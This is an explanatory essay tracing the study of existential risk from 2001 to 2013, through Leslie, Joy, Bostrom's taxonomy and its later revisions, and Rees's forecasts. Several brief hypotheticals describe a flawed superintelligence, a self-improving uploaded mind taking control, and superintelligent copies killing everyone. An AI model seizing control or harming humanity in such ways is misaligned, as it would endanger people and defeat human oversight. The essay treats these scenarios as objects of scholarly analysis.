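# How existential risk became a subject of study, 2001 to 2013

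## What had been written about human extinction before 2001?

Existential risk is the risk of a disaster that would wipe out Earth's intelligent life or permanently cripple its future. It became a subject of study between 2001 and 2013, chiefly through the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the astronomer Martin Rees and the American judge Richard Posner. People had worried about the end of the world long before then, and by 2000 scientists had written a good deal about particular ways it might happen.

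For most of history, people imagined the end of the world in religious terms, and usually expected somebody to survive it. Beard and Torres (2024) point out in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* that naturalists mostly denied that any species could die out until Georges Cuvier (1769–1832) showed that elephant-like bones from Siberia and North America came from extinct species, the mammoth and the mastodon. Novelists soon took up human extinction, as in Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826), where plague causes most of the deaths. But until the second half of the twentieth century, the only mechanism for it that scientists agreed on was the universe eventually running out of usable energy.

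### Risk, expected value and extinction

A risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The standard way to combine them is expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If one hazard has a 1 in 100 chance of killing 10,000 people and otherwise kills no one, its expected toll is 100 deaths. If a second has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, its expected toll is 8,000. On this measure the second hazard is 80 times worse, even though it will almost certainly never happen. But human extinction has never happened, so there are no past cases from which to estimate its probability, and with stakes this large, a small error in the estimate greatly changes the expected toll.

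Counting deaths also leaves out future generations, who could still be born after a disaster that killed most people but not after extinction. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, an article for the journal *Foreign Affairs*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) estimated how many people extinction would prevent from being born. He assumed that the population would stay level, that people would live about 100 years and that humanity would otherwise survive for ten million years, a typical span for a successful species. That makes 100,000 successive populations of roughly five billion, or 500 trillion people. On this estimate, the loss from a war that ended the species would be about a million times greater than the loss from a war that killed hundreds of millions.

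Adding up the future lives that extinction would prevent is easy, but whether to count them as a loss is a philosophical question. Derek Parfit's 1984 comparison of a war that kills nearly everyone with one that kills everyone became the best-known argument for taking the difference between the two seriously.

### The bomb and the atmosphere

The first mechanism of global catastrophe that scientists seriously considered seems to have been the burning of the atmosphere, according to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a paper from 2000. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, asked whether the heat of an explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, and if that energy heated the surrounding air faster than it escaped, the reaction would sustain itself and spread around the planet.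 Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to take that chance, as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

Three of the project's scientists set out the reassuring calculation in a 1946 report. They found that very hot air always lost more energy as radiation than the reactions produced, even on generous assumptions about how readily nitrogen reacts. They still asked for further work, because the argument was complicated and the experimental evidence was limited.

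In an interview with the novelist Pearl Buck, Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* expresses doubt that any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. That doubt seems right, because the 1946 argument gives reasons why the reaction should die out rather than a measured frequency of disaster.

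In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom counted the first atomic explosion as the first man-made existential risk. He reasoned that a risk exists whenever people cannot rule out a disaster with the knowledge they have, even if the disaster later turns out to have been physically impossible.

### Nuclear war and nuclear winter

Once the United States and the Soviet Union had large arsenals, war became the main worry. In *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, Beard and Bronson (2023) trace the early warnings to scientists who had helped build the bomb and to the Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955, whose signatories feared that radioactive fallout from hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Sagan complained that many policymakers dismissed talk of extinction as alarmist or irrelevant.

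By 1983 Sagan had proposed a new mechanism. Estimates of the immediate deaths from a major nuclear war ranged from several hundred million to 1.1 billion, and he and four colleagues modelled what would follow. Burning cities send up black smoke, and large bombs that explode at ground level throw fine dust into the stratosphere. The soot and dust absorb sunlight high in the air, leaving the ground below dark and cold, which people came to call nuclear winter. Sagan explained that bomb tests had never caused one because they were carried out one at a time over many years, above deserts, atolls and tundra where little could burn.

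Earlier studies had mostly confined the damage to the northern half of the world, but Sagan's group expected fine particles to cross the equator within weeks. This was the important finding for extinction. Ehrlich, Harwell, Raven and colleagues (1983) concluded in *Long-Term Biological Consequences of Nuclear War* that human numbers might therefore fall to prehistoric levels or below, and that extinction "cannot be excluded". This is a weak but careful claim, with no probability attached.

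The size of the effect is still in dispute. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress requested, identified major uncertainties and data gaps at each stage of the causal chain. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, described scientists as divided.

### Asteroids and self-copying machines

The study of dinosaurs helped prompt research on nuclear winter. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs by throwing up enough dust to block the sun. Many geologists doubted that sudden mass extinctions had happened at all until researchers identified a giant crater at Chicxulub in Mexico in 1990, as Beard and Torres recount.

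Astronomers spent the following decade looking for objects that might hit the Earth, through programmes such as NASA's Near Earth Asteroid Tracking. Impacts were the only extinction hazard for which there was something close to a proper estimate of frequency. According to figures Bostrom took from this literature, a body at least one kilometre across strikes about once every 500,000 years, which is a chance of roughly one in 5,000 per century. A body would probably need to be three to ten kilometres across to kill everyone, and bodies that large strike less often.

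Nanotechnology, at the other extreme, had no record of any kind. In his mid-1980s book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler described molecule-sized machines that could build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. Self-copying machines the size of bacteria that fed on organic matter might consume the living world, an outcome people nicknamed "grey goo". Drexler also thought nanotechnology could be difficult to control because, unlike nuclear weapons, it might not require rare isotopes or large plants that inspectors can find.

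Engineers had fairly good replies to the fear of an accident. They could avoid self-copying, make the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature, or design them so that almost any copying error would disable them. These safeguards would not stop somebody who wanted to do harm. Mark Gubrud added in 2000 that rival states with such technology would have strong reasons to race for more weapons and, in a crisis, to strike first. All of these arguments were about a design, because nobody had built a replicator, and nobody has built one to this day.

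### John Leslie's *The End of the World*

The book that brought these scattered hazards together was *The End of the World: The Science and Ethics of Human Extinction*, which John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada, published in 1996. It was not quite the first of its kind. Beard and Bronson give that place to Isaac Asimov's *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979). But Leslie wrote as a philosopher, with an interest in how probable each ending was and whether it would matter. The electrical engineer Ronald Bracewell reproduced the full list of threats in a review, Times Higher Education's *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996):

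| Leslie's group | Threats |
|---|---|
| Already well recognised | Nuclear war; biological warfare; chemical warfare; destruction of the ozone layer; greenhouse effect; pollution; disease |
| Often unrecognised, natural | Volcanic eruptions; asteroids and comets; an ice age caused by an interstellar cloud; a nearby supernova; other astronomical explosions; unpredictable breakdown of a complex system; something unknown |
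| Often unrecognised, man-made | Unwillingness to rear children; genetic engineering; nanotechnology; computers; failure of some other crucial technology; a new big bang made in a laboratory; an all-destroying phase transition; extraterrestrials; something unknown |
| From philosophy | Threats associated with religions; Schopenhauer's pessimism; negative utilitarianism; the prisoner's dilemma |

The last row is unusual. Negative utilitarians hold that morality is about reducing suffering, and an empty planet contains none. In a prisoner's dilemma, such as an arms race, each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. In *The end is nigh*, a summary for newspaper readers that came out a month before the book, Leslie (1996) also complained of philosophers who teach that merely possible people have no right to be born. He thought this doctrine would itself threaten survival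 if anyone listened to them.

For each danger, Leslie asked what would have to go wrong for nobody to survive. He worried that global warming could release methane from thawing land and the sea bed, which would trap more heat and release still more methane. He thought the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, had set worst cases aside to reach a consensus. With biological weapons, he thought an attacker might vaccinate its own population, only for the vaccine to fail.

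Leslie's list also includes a phase transition. Space may contain a field that sits like a ball in a hollow on a hillside, and a violent enough physics experiment might knock it out. The change would then spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Leslie thought triggering it would take far more energy than any accelerator of the time could produce.

Leslie expected grey goo to be two or three centuries away, and regarded ordinary computers as the nearer danger because they controlled nuclear weapons and ran information systems that might break down catastrophically. Artificial intelligence researchers often expected machines to overtake humans during the coming century, and several thought it might be good if machines replaced humans entirely. Leslie objected that a clever computer might not be conscious, in which case its life would be worth nothing to it.

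In the book, Leslie felt "inclined to say" that humanity's chance of surviving the next five centuries was "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". Bostrom, in a 2006 essay for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, restated this as a risk of extinction above 30 per cent. In the newspaper summary, Leslie first put the risk at 5 per cent, then raised it to 40 per cent to allow for the doomsday argument, which holds that people alive now would be surprisingly early among all humans if the species had a long future. Leaving that argument aside, Leslie (2002), in *'Doom soon' scenarios*, gave humanity about an 80 per cent chance of lasting millions of years and named biological warfare as the most likely cause of an early end.

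Leslie had declined to combine the separate risks mathematically when he estimated the total, on the ground that it could not exceed 100 per cent. This annoyed Bracewell, who said in Times Higher Education that actuaries combine risks of death all the time. If there are ten independent hazards with a 5 per cent chance each, the chance of surviving them all is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. The total risk is therefore about 40 per cent, and adding more hazards can never push it past 100. So Leslie's excuse was a poor one. Still, the actuary's method needs a probability for each hazard, and apart from asteroids Leslie had hardly any that were better than guesses, so combining them would only have made his total look more reliable.

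Bostrom still relied on the book. He cited it in six places in his 2002 paper, on subjects as different as plutonium stocks, past mass extinctions and the ethics of extinction, and referred readers to its first two chapters for detail on the hazards, as there were few other sources. He did not accept all its conclusions. He thought it a mistake to apply the doomsday argument to humanity's actual case, and he left supernovae, supervolcanoes and air pollution off his own list because he considered them too unlikely to cause human extinction.

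### Bill Joy and the proposal to stop

Leslie's readers were mostly academics. The subject reached a much larger public in April 2000, when *Wired* magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together as technologies whose products could copy themselves. By robotics he meant machines intelligent enough to displace people. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, an engineered germ or self-copying machine can multiply after its release, and a small group might make one without a state's resources.

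Joy proposed giving up some of the research, "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", in a passage that Beard and Torres quote. Bostrom thought such bans were unlikely to hold, since somebody will probably develop any feasible technology with large commercial potential, and with self-replicating machines a single breach could be fatal. The danger of a single breach can also support Joy's position, because it makes stopping before the knowledge exists the safest choice. Their disagreement depended on whether governments could detect and prevent such research everywhere, and neither man could settle that question.

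### No common name or scale

Joy wrote about three hazards and Leslie more than twenty, but most experts on any one hazard worked only on that one. People writing about these dangers had no common term for what they feared. Compton had spoken of "the ultimate catastrophe", the philosopher John Somerville founded a society against "nuclear omnicide" in 1983, and Leslie wrote of "Doom Soon".

No one had settled which disasters should count or how to compare them. Ehrlich and colleagues mentioned a collapse to prehistoric numbers and extinction in the same sentence, and left open whether a collapse with no recovery would be nearly as bad as extinction. Leslie's list is organized by familiarity and origin, so a reader cannot tell from it whether to fear volcanoes more than viruses. An astronomer could state a hazard's rate per century, while a nanotechnologist had only an imagined machine to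 go on, and no one had proposed a way to compare the two.

Bostrom complained that scholars had done more work on the habits of the dung fly than on existential risk. He presented an early version of his paper in Palo Alto in April 2001, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded to prepare for nanotechnology.

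## What did Bostrom mean by an existential risk?

Bostrom turned his Palo Alto talk into a paper within the year. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a notice on the Foresight Institute's website, he called the paper a "beefed-up version" of the talk and wondered whether it could become a white paper for the institute. He dates the first version to 2001. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published the paper in March 2002, while he was working in Yale's philosophy department.

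The journal had begun as the *Journal of Transhumanism*, and Bostrom was a transhumanist. Transhumanists hope that people will use technology to outgrow the present limits of the human body and mind. Bostrom used "posthumanity" to mean a society of beings with much greater capacities and much longer lives than people have now. This idea appears in three of his four kinds of existential disaster, and it caused much of the later trouble with his definition.

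### A grid of harms

Bostrom measured a risk along three dimensions. Scope is the number of people in danger, intensity is how badly each of them would suffer, and probability is the best estimate anyone can currently make that the harm will happen. He set probability aside and crossed scope with intensity, which gives six cells:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | A fatal car crash |
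| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

An endurable harm may be dreadful, but its victims can recover from it or find ways to cope. Bostrom's examples were a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade. A terminal harm kills its victims or cripples them for good, leaving them unable to live anything like the life they hope for. It could be permanent brain damage or a life sentence in prison for one person, or permanent enslavement for a whole people.

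Bostrom classified existential risks as global in scope and terminal in intensity. He defined an existential risk as one that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

Annihilation here means the end of all intelligent life that originated on Earth. *Homo sapiens* could disappear without this happening if people gradually evolved into something else or left intelligent machines behind.

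The rest of the definition covers disasters with survivors. "Permanently" rules out a dark age that ends after a thousand years. "Drastically" rules out small lasting losses, such as the disappearance of one language. "Potential" means that the comparison is with what intelligent life could have become, not with how people live now, so a society could be richer and happier than today's and still be the result of an existential disaster.

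### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom sorted these disasters into four kinds, with some names that echo T. S. Eliot's poem about the world ending in a whimper. A bang is the sudden extinction of Earth's intelligent life, by accident or on purpose. He listed eleven possible bangs, roughly in order of how likely he thought each was to cause extinction, as a starting point for discussion. Deliberate misuse of molecular nanotechnology came first and nuclear war second, while asteroids and runaway global warming came last. Those in between included badly programmed superintelligence, engineered germs, physics experiments and a catch-all for anything unforeseen.

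The germs had a recent precedent in a mousepox virus that Australian researchers had accidentally produced while trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice. It killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones.

The oddest bang, which Bostrom ranked third, was that the world might be a computer simulation that somebody could switch off. He argued separately that if future civilizations run huge numbers of detailed simulations of their ancestors, most minds like ours will exist inside simulations. He thought it would be dishonest to leave this risk off his list just because it sounded frivolous.

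In a crunch, human life goes on but never develops into posthumanity. Civilization might collapse and be unable to rebuild because people had already used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals. A world government might stop technological progress, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, or the technology might prove too difficult. Bostrom also listed a fall in inherited intelligence, an idea with an ugly history in eugenics, but he thought it would act far too slowly to matter and noted that IQ scores had been rising. He considered crunches much less likely than bangs.

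In a shriek, posthumanity arrives, but only in a narrow form that leaves out most of what would have been desirable. Bostrom imagined somebody copying a human mind onto a computer. The copy could run faster and make itself more intelligent, then use that intelligence to improve itself further, and soon be powerful enough to stop anyone else from following. The future would then reflect one selfish person's tastes. A flawed superintelligence or an intolerant world government could have a similar effect.

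In a "whimper", a posthuman civilization slowly loses what made it valuable. Bostrom's main example was evolution. Minds that run on computers could copy themselves almost instantly, so selection among them would be far faster than among animals. Minds that spent everything on growth would out-compete those that spent some of their resources on things people now value, such as play, and the winners might not even be conscious. Taxing the fast-growing minds to protect the others would work only if every society did it, since any society that refused would outgrow its neighbours. Bostrom concluded that the only escape might be a "singleton", a single agent at the highest level of organization, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence.

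This proposal involves a world government, which his other lists include as a way of losing the future. The two positions are consistent because a world government can be good or bad, but anyone who builds one to prevent a whimper takes on some risk of a shriek.

### Four cases

Suppose a nuclear war kills most people and leaves scattered survivors. The harm is global, so the classification depends on whether it is terminal. If the survivors' descendants rebuild an industrial society, even after several centuries, the war was endurable. If they farm and herd for the rest of human history, it was a crunch. If they soon die out, it was a bang. Nobody could know the outcome beforehand, but Bostrom would still count such a war as an existential risk because nobody could be sure humanity would survive.

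Bostrom excluded a war between India and Pakistan, which he thought would be terminal only for the cities it hit. But if a risk exists whenever people cannot be sure that a catastrophe won't happen, excluding such a war requires more certainty about its effects than he offered. The test seems to need a minimum probability, which he did not give.

A global tyranny could fall into any of three of Bostrom's categories. If it falls after ten years, it is endurable. If surveillance makes it impossible to overthrow and it halts technology near the present level, it is a crunch. If it rules a posthuman society and permits only a tiny part of the good that such a society could contain, it is a shriek. The line between a crunch and a shriek depends on technology, not on the amount of oppression, so people might suffer equally under both permanent regimes.

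Ageing should count as an existential risk on the grid, but it does not meet the formal definition. It is global and terminal because it threatens everyone alive with death, but new generations replace the people who die. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, says this problem prompted Bostrom to add a "transgenerational" level of scope by 2008, for harms that affect all future generations as well as everyone now alive.

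Torres thought the new level mixed up space and time. A mutation that a parent passes on affects one person today and many people over the centuries, so it is personal in space and transgenerational in time. In Torres's version, an existential risk is global in space, transgenerational in time and terminal in intensity.

Bostrom had noticed a related puzzle in 2002. If a good posthuman future must include as many people alive now as possible, even a smooth transition eighty years later would be a shriek, because nearly all of them would be dead. He left open whether to define a desirable future that way.

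The last case is a peaceful, fair society that lasts a billion years without major technological progress. Nobody in it dies early or is oppressed, but it is still a crunch because posthumanity never arrives. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) point out that this puts such a future in the same class as extinction in a nuclear war, and they suspect many people would find that hard to accept.

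### Why trial and error fails

People have mostly learned to manage danger by suffering accidents and adjusting afterwards. Bostrom argued that this cannot work for existential risks, because either nobody would be left to apply the lesson or the damage would be permanent. Societies would have to anticipate new threats and pay to prevent them before seeing any proof. He doubted that human instincts or existing institutions were suited to this, because they had developed in response to wild animals, epidemics, wars and industrial accidents, none of which had decided the fate of the species.

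Bostrom somewhat overstated his case when he wrote that existential risks offer "no opportunity to learn from errors". In a footnote he conceded that small meteor strikes help scientists estimate the chance of large ones. People can also learn from limited epidemics and nuclear false alarms. His argument is strongest for hazards that have no smaller version, such as the first self-copying machine to escape.

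Even when people can see a danger coming, they have weak incentives to pay for preventing it. Economists call such protection a public good, because everyone benefits whether or not they contribute. Suppose deflecting an asteroid would cost $10 billion and be worth $100 billion to the world. A country with 4 per cent of the world's people would receive about $4 billion of this, so it would do better to wait for another country to pay. If every country reasons this way, nobody deflects the asteroid. Most of the people who would benefit may also not be born yet, so they can't vote or pay.

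Bostrom wanted an international framework for sharing the costs. He saw that it might fail, because a few countries could ignore a ban and others could hold out for a bribe, even if every country would gain from signing.

### Force against a state

The paper's most contentious recommendation was that powerful states should be ready to use pre-emptive force as a last resort. Bostrom asked readers to imagine that a leading laboratory has just built a machine that can assemble a large range of objects atom by atom. Designs for destructive replicators are already on the internet, defences will be much harder to build, and other laboratories are close behind because most of the research is public. Sooner or later a hate group or a lone killer will get the technology and destroy the biosphere. In that situation, he argued, the only option is to stop the technology from spreading until defences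 are ready.

Bostrom hoped most countries would accept temporary limits and inspections. If some refused, he thought the others should try persuasion and pressure, then threaten or use force if those failed, even against a country that had attacked nobody. He regarded a decision to go ahead without adequate regulation as itself an act of aggression. He called intervention "a responsibility that must not be abrogated", but said that force should be no greater than necessary and that compensation for the country's people might be appropriate. He wanted the public to think about such cases in advance because democracies find it hard to act before a danger has been demonstrated, and here the first demonstration might be the existential disaster itself.

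The example is persuasive partly because Bostrom assumed that everyone in it knows the weapon is feasible and that defences lag behind. A real government would have to infer this from intelligence about a secret programme, and could easily be wrong. In March 2003, a year after the paper appeared, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over stockpiles of banned weapons that inspectors never found.

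An attack also has its own dangers. Suppose a weapons programme has a 20 per cent chance of ending humanity and a strike would cut this to 5 per cent. If the strike has a 10 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war that ends humanity instead, the total risk falls to about 14.5 per cent. If the chance of such a war is 20 per cent, the total risk rises to 24 per cent. No government would know these probabilities, though the decision depends on them.

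Cremer and Kemp object to the wider approach behind such proposals, arguing that it favours dangerous countermeasures and may be especially open to misuse and to "securitisation", in which leaders treat a problem as an emergency that justifies exceptional powers. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay about one of Bostrom's later proposals, similarly argues that empowering a global government would probably increase existential risk overall.

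These objections do not refute the principle. If a strike were the only way to prevent near-certain extinction, it is hard to see how respect for borders could justify holding back. But the objections do count against building public support for pre-emption ahead of time, because people who have accepted it in the extreme case may find it easier to accept in a doubtful one.

### The scheme of 2013

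Bostrom later reworked the classification. *The concept of existential risk* (2011) contained an improved version, and *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, published in the journal *Global Policy* in 2013, contained the final one. He now defined an existential risk as a threat of either the "premature extinction" of intelligent life from Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential to develop in desirable ways.

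The four new kinds depend on technological maturity, which means having close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that anyone could feasibly achieve. They correspond roughly to the old ones:

| Kind in 2013 | What happens | Nearest kind in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | Bang |
| Permanent stagnation | Civilization levels off, collapses for good or keeps collapsing, and never reaches maturity | Crunch |
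| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that is irredeemably flawed | Shriek |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them | Whimper |

The revision closed several gaps. For example, the universe will eventually run out of usable energy, and in 2002 Bostrom had to explain separately why such an ending would not be an existential disaster. The revised definition excluded it with the word "premature".

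Slow extinction had also been hard to classify. If birth rates fell until the last people died of old age, the end would be too gradual to count as a bang. It would not be a crunch, because human life would not continue, or a whimper, because there would be no posthuman civilization. In the new scheme it counts as extinction. Bostrom had listed conquest by aliens in the distant future as a whimper, although it has nothing to do with how a civilization evolves. It fits more naturally under subsequent ruination.

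Technological maturity also depends less on what happens to human bodies than posthumanity does. But Bostrom had not abandoned the older idea. Cremer and Kemp quote a passage from the 2013 paper where he says that permanently ruling out a transformation of human biology may itself be an existential catastrophe.

### A tyranny with a small chance of escape

Bostrom kept the requirement that the loss be permanent, which is a problem when nobody can tell whether a loss will be permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that controls the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escaping. It would be strange not to call the takeover an existential catastrophe, since people have the same reasons to prevent it as to prevent a permanent loss. But if humanity does escape, the loss was not permanent, so the takeover would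 not meet Bostrom's definition.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Suppose a regime takes over the world, leaving people a 1 in 100 chance of escaping its rule. If a free future is worth 100 and a future under the regime is worth nothing, the takeover cuts expected value from 100 to 1. It is therefore an existential catastrophe when it happens, even if people later escape. If the chance of escape then disappears, expected value falls from 1 to 0, which is another existential catastrophe. If people do escape, expected value rises from 1 to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this an existential eucatastrophe, using J. R. R. Tolkien's word for a sudden turn for the better.

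Greaves (2023) makes the definition more exact in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* by using immediate, painless extinction as the benchmark. Let *V* be the expected value of the future as things stand, *C* its expected value if the event happens, and *X* its expected value if humanity dies out at once. The event is an existential catastrophe if *V* − *C* is greater than *a* × (*V* − *X*), where *a* is a large fraction such as 0.9. In the takeover example, *V* is 100, *C* is 1 and *X* is 0. With *a* set to 0.9, the loss of 99 exceeds the threshold of 90, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe.

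Choosing which probabilities to use is harder. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that advanced AI has secretly made permanent while the public still has good reason to hope for its overthrow. If people simply update their probabilities when they learn the truth, expected value collapses, and the discovery itself counts as an existential catastrophe even though it changed nothing. Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, a method that counts only what an event would cause, not what it would reveal. Under this method, the takeover counts as the catastrophe, and the discovery is only evidence of it.

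An expected-value definition lets in some strange cases. If a sadist created an astronomical number of people, tortured them all for a century and then died, the loss could be as large as from extinction, even though life afterwards returned to normal. Greaves accepts that one might want to restore the requirement of permanence to exclude this case. It is so unrealistic that it probably matters little in practice.

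### Whose potential?

None of these revisions settles what humanity's potential consists of, and Torres thinks no fact could settle it. A transhumanist may see that potential in ever greater intelligence and productivity, while someone else may see it in a return to hunting and gathering. "Intelligent life" is also vague. It is unclear, for example, whether intelligent life would survive if a volcanic winter killed every human but spared the chimpanzees.

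Torres also describes a computer copy of a religious extremist's mind that copies itself and becomes superintelligent. The copies kill everyone, then settle the cosmos and flourish. Intelligent life from Earth has survived and arguably fulfilled its potential, so by Bostrom's definition no existential disaster has occurred. The example weakens the definition less than it seems to, because Bostrom's first shriek was a very similar takeover. It is a counterexample only for those who agree that the killers' civilization is as good as what it replaced, and Torres concedes in a footnote that the case assumes something like the transhumanist idea of potential. To solve the problem, Torres defined the victims as the present population or any future population "that we care about". This definition still depends on values, but it makes that dependence explicit.

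Cremer and Kemp accept that an unrepresentative view may be correct, but think it dangerous for a field that speaks for all of humanity to rely on one. Beard and Torres trace the field's first wave to an explicitly transhumanist outlook, which few people seem to share. Cremer and Kemp cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association in which 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men. The 2024 version of *Democratising Risk* recommends studying extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of extinction and of different forms of society.

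Some transhumanists also objected to Bostrom's idea of existential risk. Steve Fuller, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies in 2015, called it "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because it treated risk as a threat.

Researchers can separate the facts from the ethics fairly well for extinction, because they can estimate how likely an asteroid or a virus is to kill everyone without agreeing on how bad that would be. This is harder for a permanent tyranny or a collapse without recovery, which count as existential catastrophes only because they are so bad. Greaves argues that a definition limited to extinction would leave out these cases, and that people who do not think extinction is especially bad may still want a word that covers such outcomes.

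Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest using the term "extinction risk" wherever it is enough. For the wider class, they take "value" to mean whatever people care about. Someone who thinks a fair, low-technology society is as good as any other future can then use their definition and deny that such a society would be a catastrophe. This answers the objection that the concept requires transhumanism, although plateauing is still on Bostrom's 2013 list of disasters. But it also means that two researchers could agree on every forecast and still give different probabilities of existential catastrophe, because only one of them counts a billion years of such a society as a loss.

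## What did Martin Rees predict, and was he right?

Martin Rees, a Cambridge cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave the best-known probability from these years, which his publishers wrongly presented as humanity's chance of survival. In 2003 he published a popular book about the dangers that new technology might bring during the twenty-first century. He had called it *Our Final Century?*. In *The world in 2050 and beyond*, Rees (2014) recalled that his publisher deleted the question mark and that the American publishers changed the title to *Our Final Hour*.

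### What the odds were about

Rees put the odds at "no better than 50-50" that present civilization would last to the end of the century. Tickell quoted the sentence in a review, *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, and expressed more faith in human ingenuity. In *Our Fragile Future*, an interview with Vision about the book, Rees explained that he had meant a 50 per cent chance of a setback to civilization as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and that he thought it "unlikely that everyone is going to be wiped out". He repeated in 2014 that he had not expected humanity to wipe itself out.

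The book's packaging gave a different impression. The British edition was subtitled *The 50-50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*, and the blurb for Rees's *Our final hour* (2003) gave humanity an even chance of surviving the next century. Rees's own language was sometimes as strong. In *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, a newspaper essay he wrote just before the book's publication, Rees (2003) warned that one person's mistake "could do us all in".

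On Bostrom's grid, a setback like a nuclear war is global but endurable, unless civilization never recovers. Rees's 50 per cent therefore can't be compared with Leslie's 30 per cent, which was a risk of extinction. Someone could accept Rees's figure and still put the chance of an existential disaster at 1 per cent.

Rees seems to have estimated the figure by judgement rather than calculated it. He told Vision that his odds showed he was "very open-minded" about whether things would get better or end in some kind of catastrophe. He also thought only an optimist could call a disaster on the scale of nuclear war unlikely, and the Cold War gives this view some support. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of disaster in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. If he was anywhere near right, that one crisis carried most of the risk that Rees gave for a whole century.

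But Rees's numbers were loose. In the 2014 lecture he also estimated that an asteroid big enough to cause a global catastrophe hits about every ten million years, and that nuclear catastrophe was some 10,000 times likelier than such an impact in any one year of the Cold War. Together, these estimates imply a nuclear risk of 0.1 per cent a year, or about 4 per cent for the whole Cold War, far below Kennedy's odds for one crisis.

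Nobody can check the prediction until 2100, and the years since 2003 are only weak evidence about it. A 50 per cent risk spread evenly over a century comes to about 0.7 per cent a year. At that rate, civilization had an 85 per cent chance of getting from 2003 to 2026 without such a setback. Rees expected the danger to grow as technology improved, which makes the lack of a setback so far even weaker evidence.

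### How small groups could do great harm

The book covers nuclear war, climate change, asteroids, nanotechnology and accidents at particle colliders, but Rees's main argument is about who will be able to cause a disaster. A few people have always wanted to destroy on a huge scale, but until recently each could do only limited damage. Nuclear weapons did not change this much, because making one takes elaborate equipment that is hard to hide. But biotechnology equipment is small and also has peaceful uses, and many more people learn the techniques every year.

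The chance of a catastrophe depends heavily on how many people are able to start one. Suppose *N* people can each do so, and each has a probability *p* of doing it in a given year, through malice or by mistake. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is one in a million, that chance is about 1 in 100,000 a year for ten national leaders and about 63 per cent a year for a million people.

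In the 2003 essay, Rees imagined this extreme as millions of fingers on the button of a doomsday machine. He doubted that the world would reach it, because a society that close to destruction would be as unstable as a very tall house of cards. Long before then, he thought, millions of people would be able to cause harm on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks of the time. People would know that nobody could prevent the next attack, and society might decay under the strain.

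One of Rees's examples was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. The cult had tried and failed to obtain a sample of the Ebola virus. According to doc.surf's encyclopedia entry on his book *Our Final Hour*, Rees claimed that the cult could by now make the virus in its laboratory near Mount Fuji, with ingredients and instructions from the internet. This claim leaves out the practical skill such work takes.

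Professional scientists soon did comparable things. In 2011 Dutch and American groups showed that it was surprisingly easy to make the H5N1 bird flu virus more virulent and more transmissible. They justified such "gain-of-function" experiments as a way to prepare vaccines before a natural strain changed in the same way. Critics answered that the new virus might escape or that terrorists might use it. The US government stopped funding the work in 2014 and relaxed the ban three years later. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had built the extinct horsepox virus from scratch, which implied that somebody could build smallpox too.

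Rees didn't expect terrorists with definite political aims to release a virus, because they could not control where it spread. He was more afraid of a lone fanatic with biological training who believed there were too many people in the world and did not care who died. He also thought modern societies would break down more easily than medieval ones. English villages kept functioning when the Black Death killed half their people, but a modern country might be in serious trouble once its hospitals overflowed, which could happen at a death rate below 1 per cent.

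Rees thought regulation would not help much. At a 1975 meeting at Asilomar in California, biologists had agreed not to do certain genetic experiments, but the profession had since become much larger, more international and more commercial. He expected worldwide rules on biotechnology to work about as well as the drug laws. Even rules that some people evade can be worth having, though. If they halved the number of capable people in the calculation above, the yearly risk would fall from 63 to 39 per cent, which is still too high to keep anyone safe for long.

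### The wager

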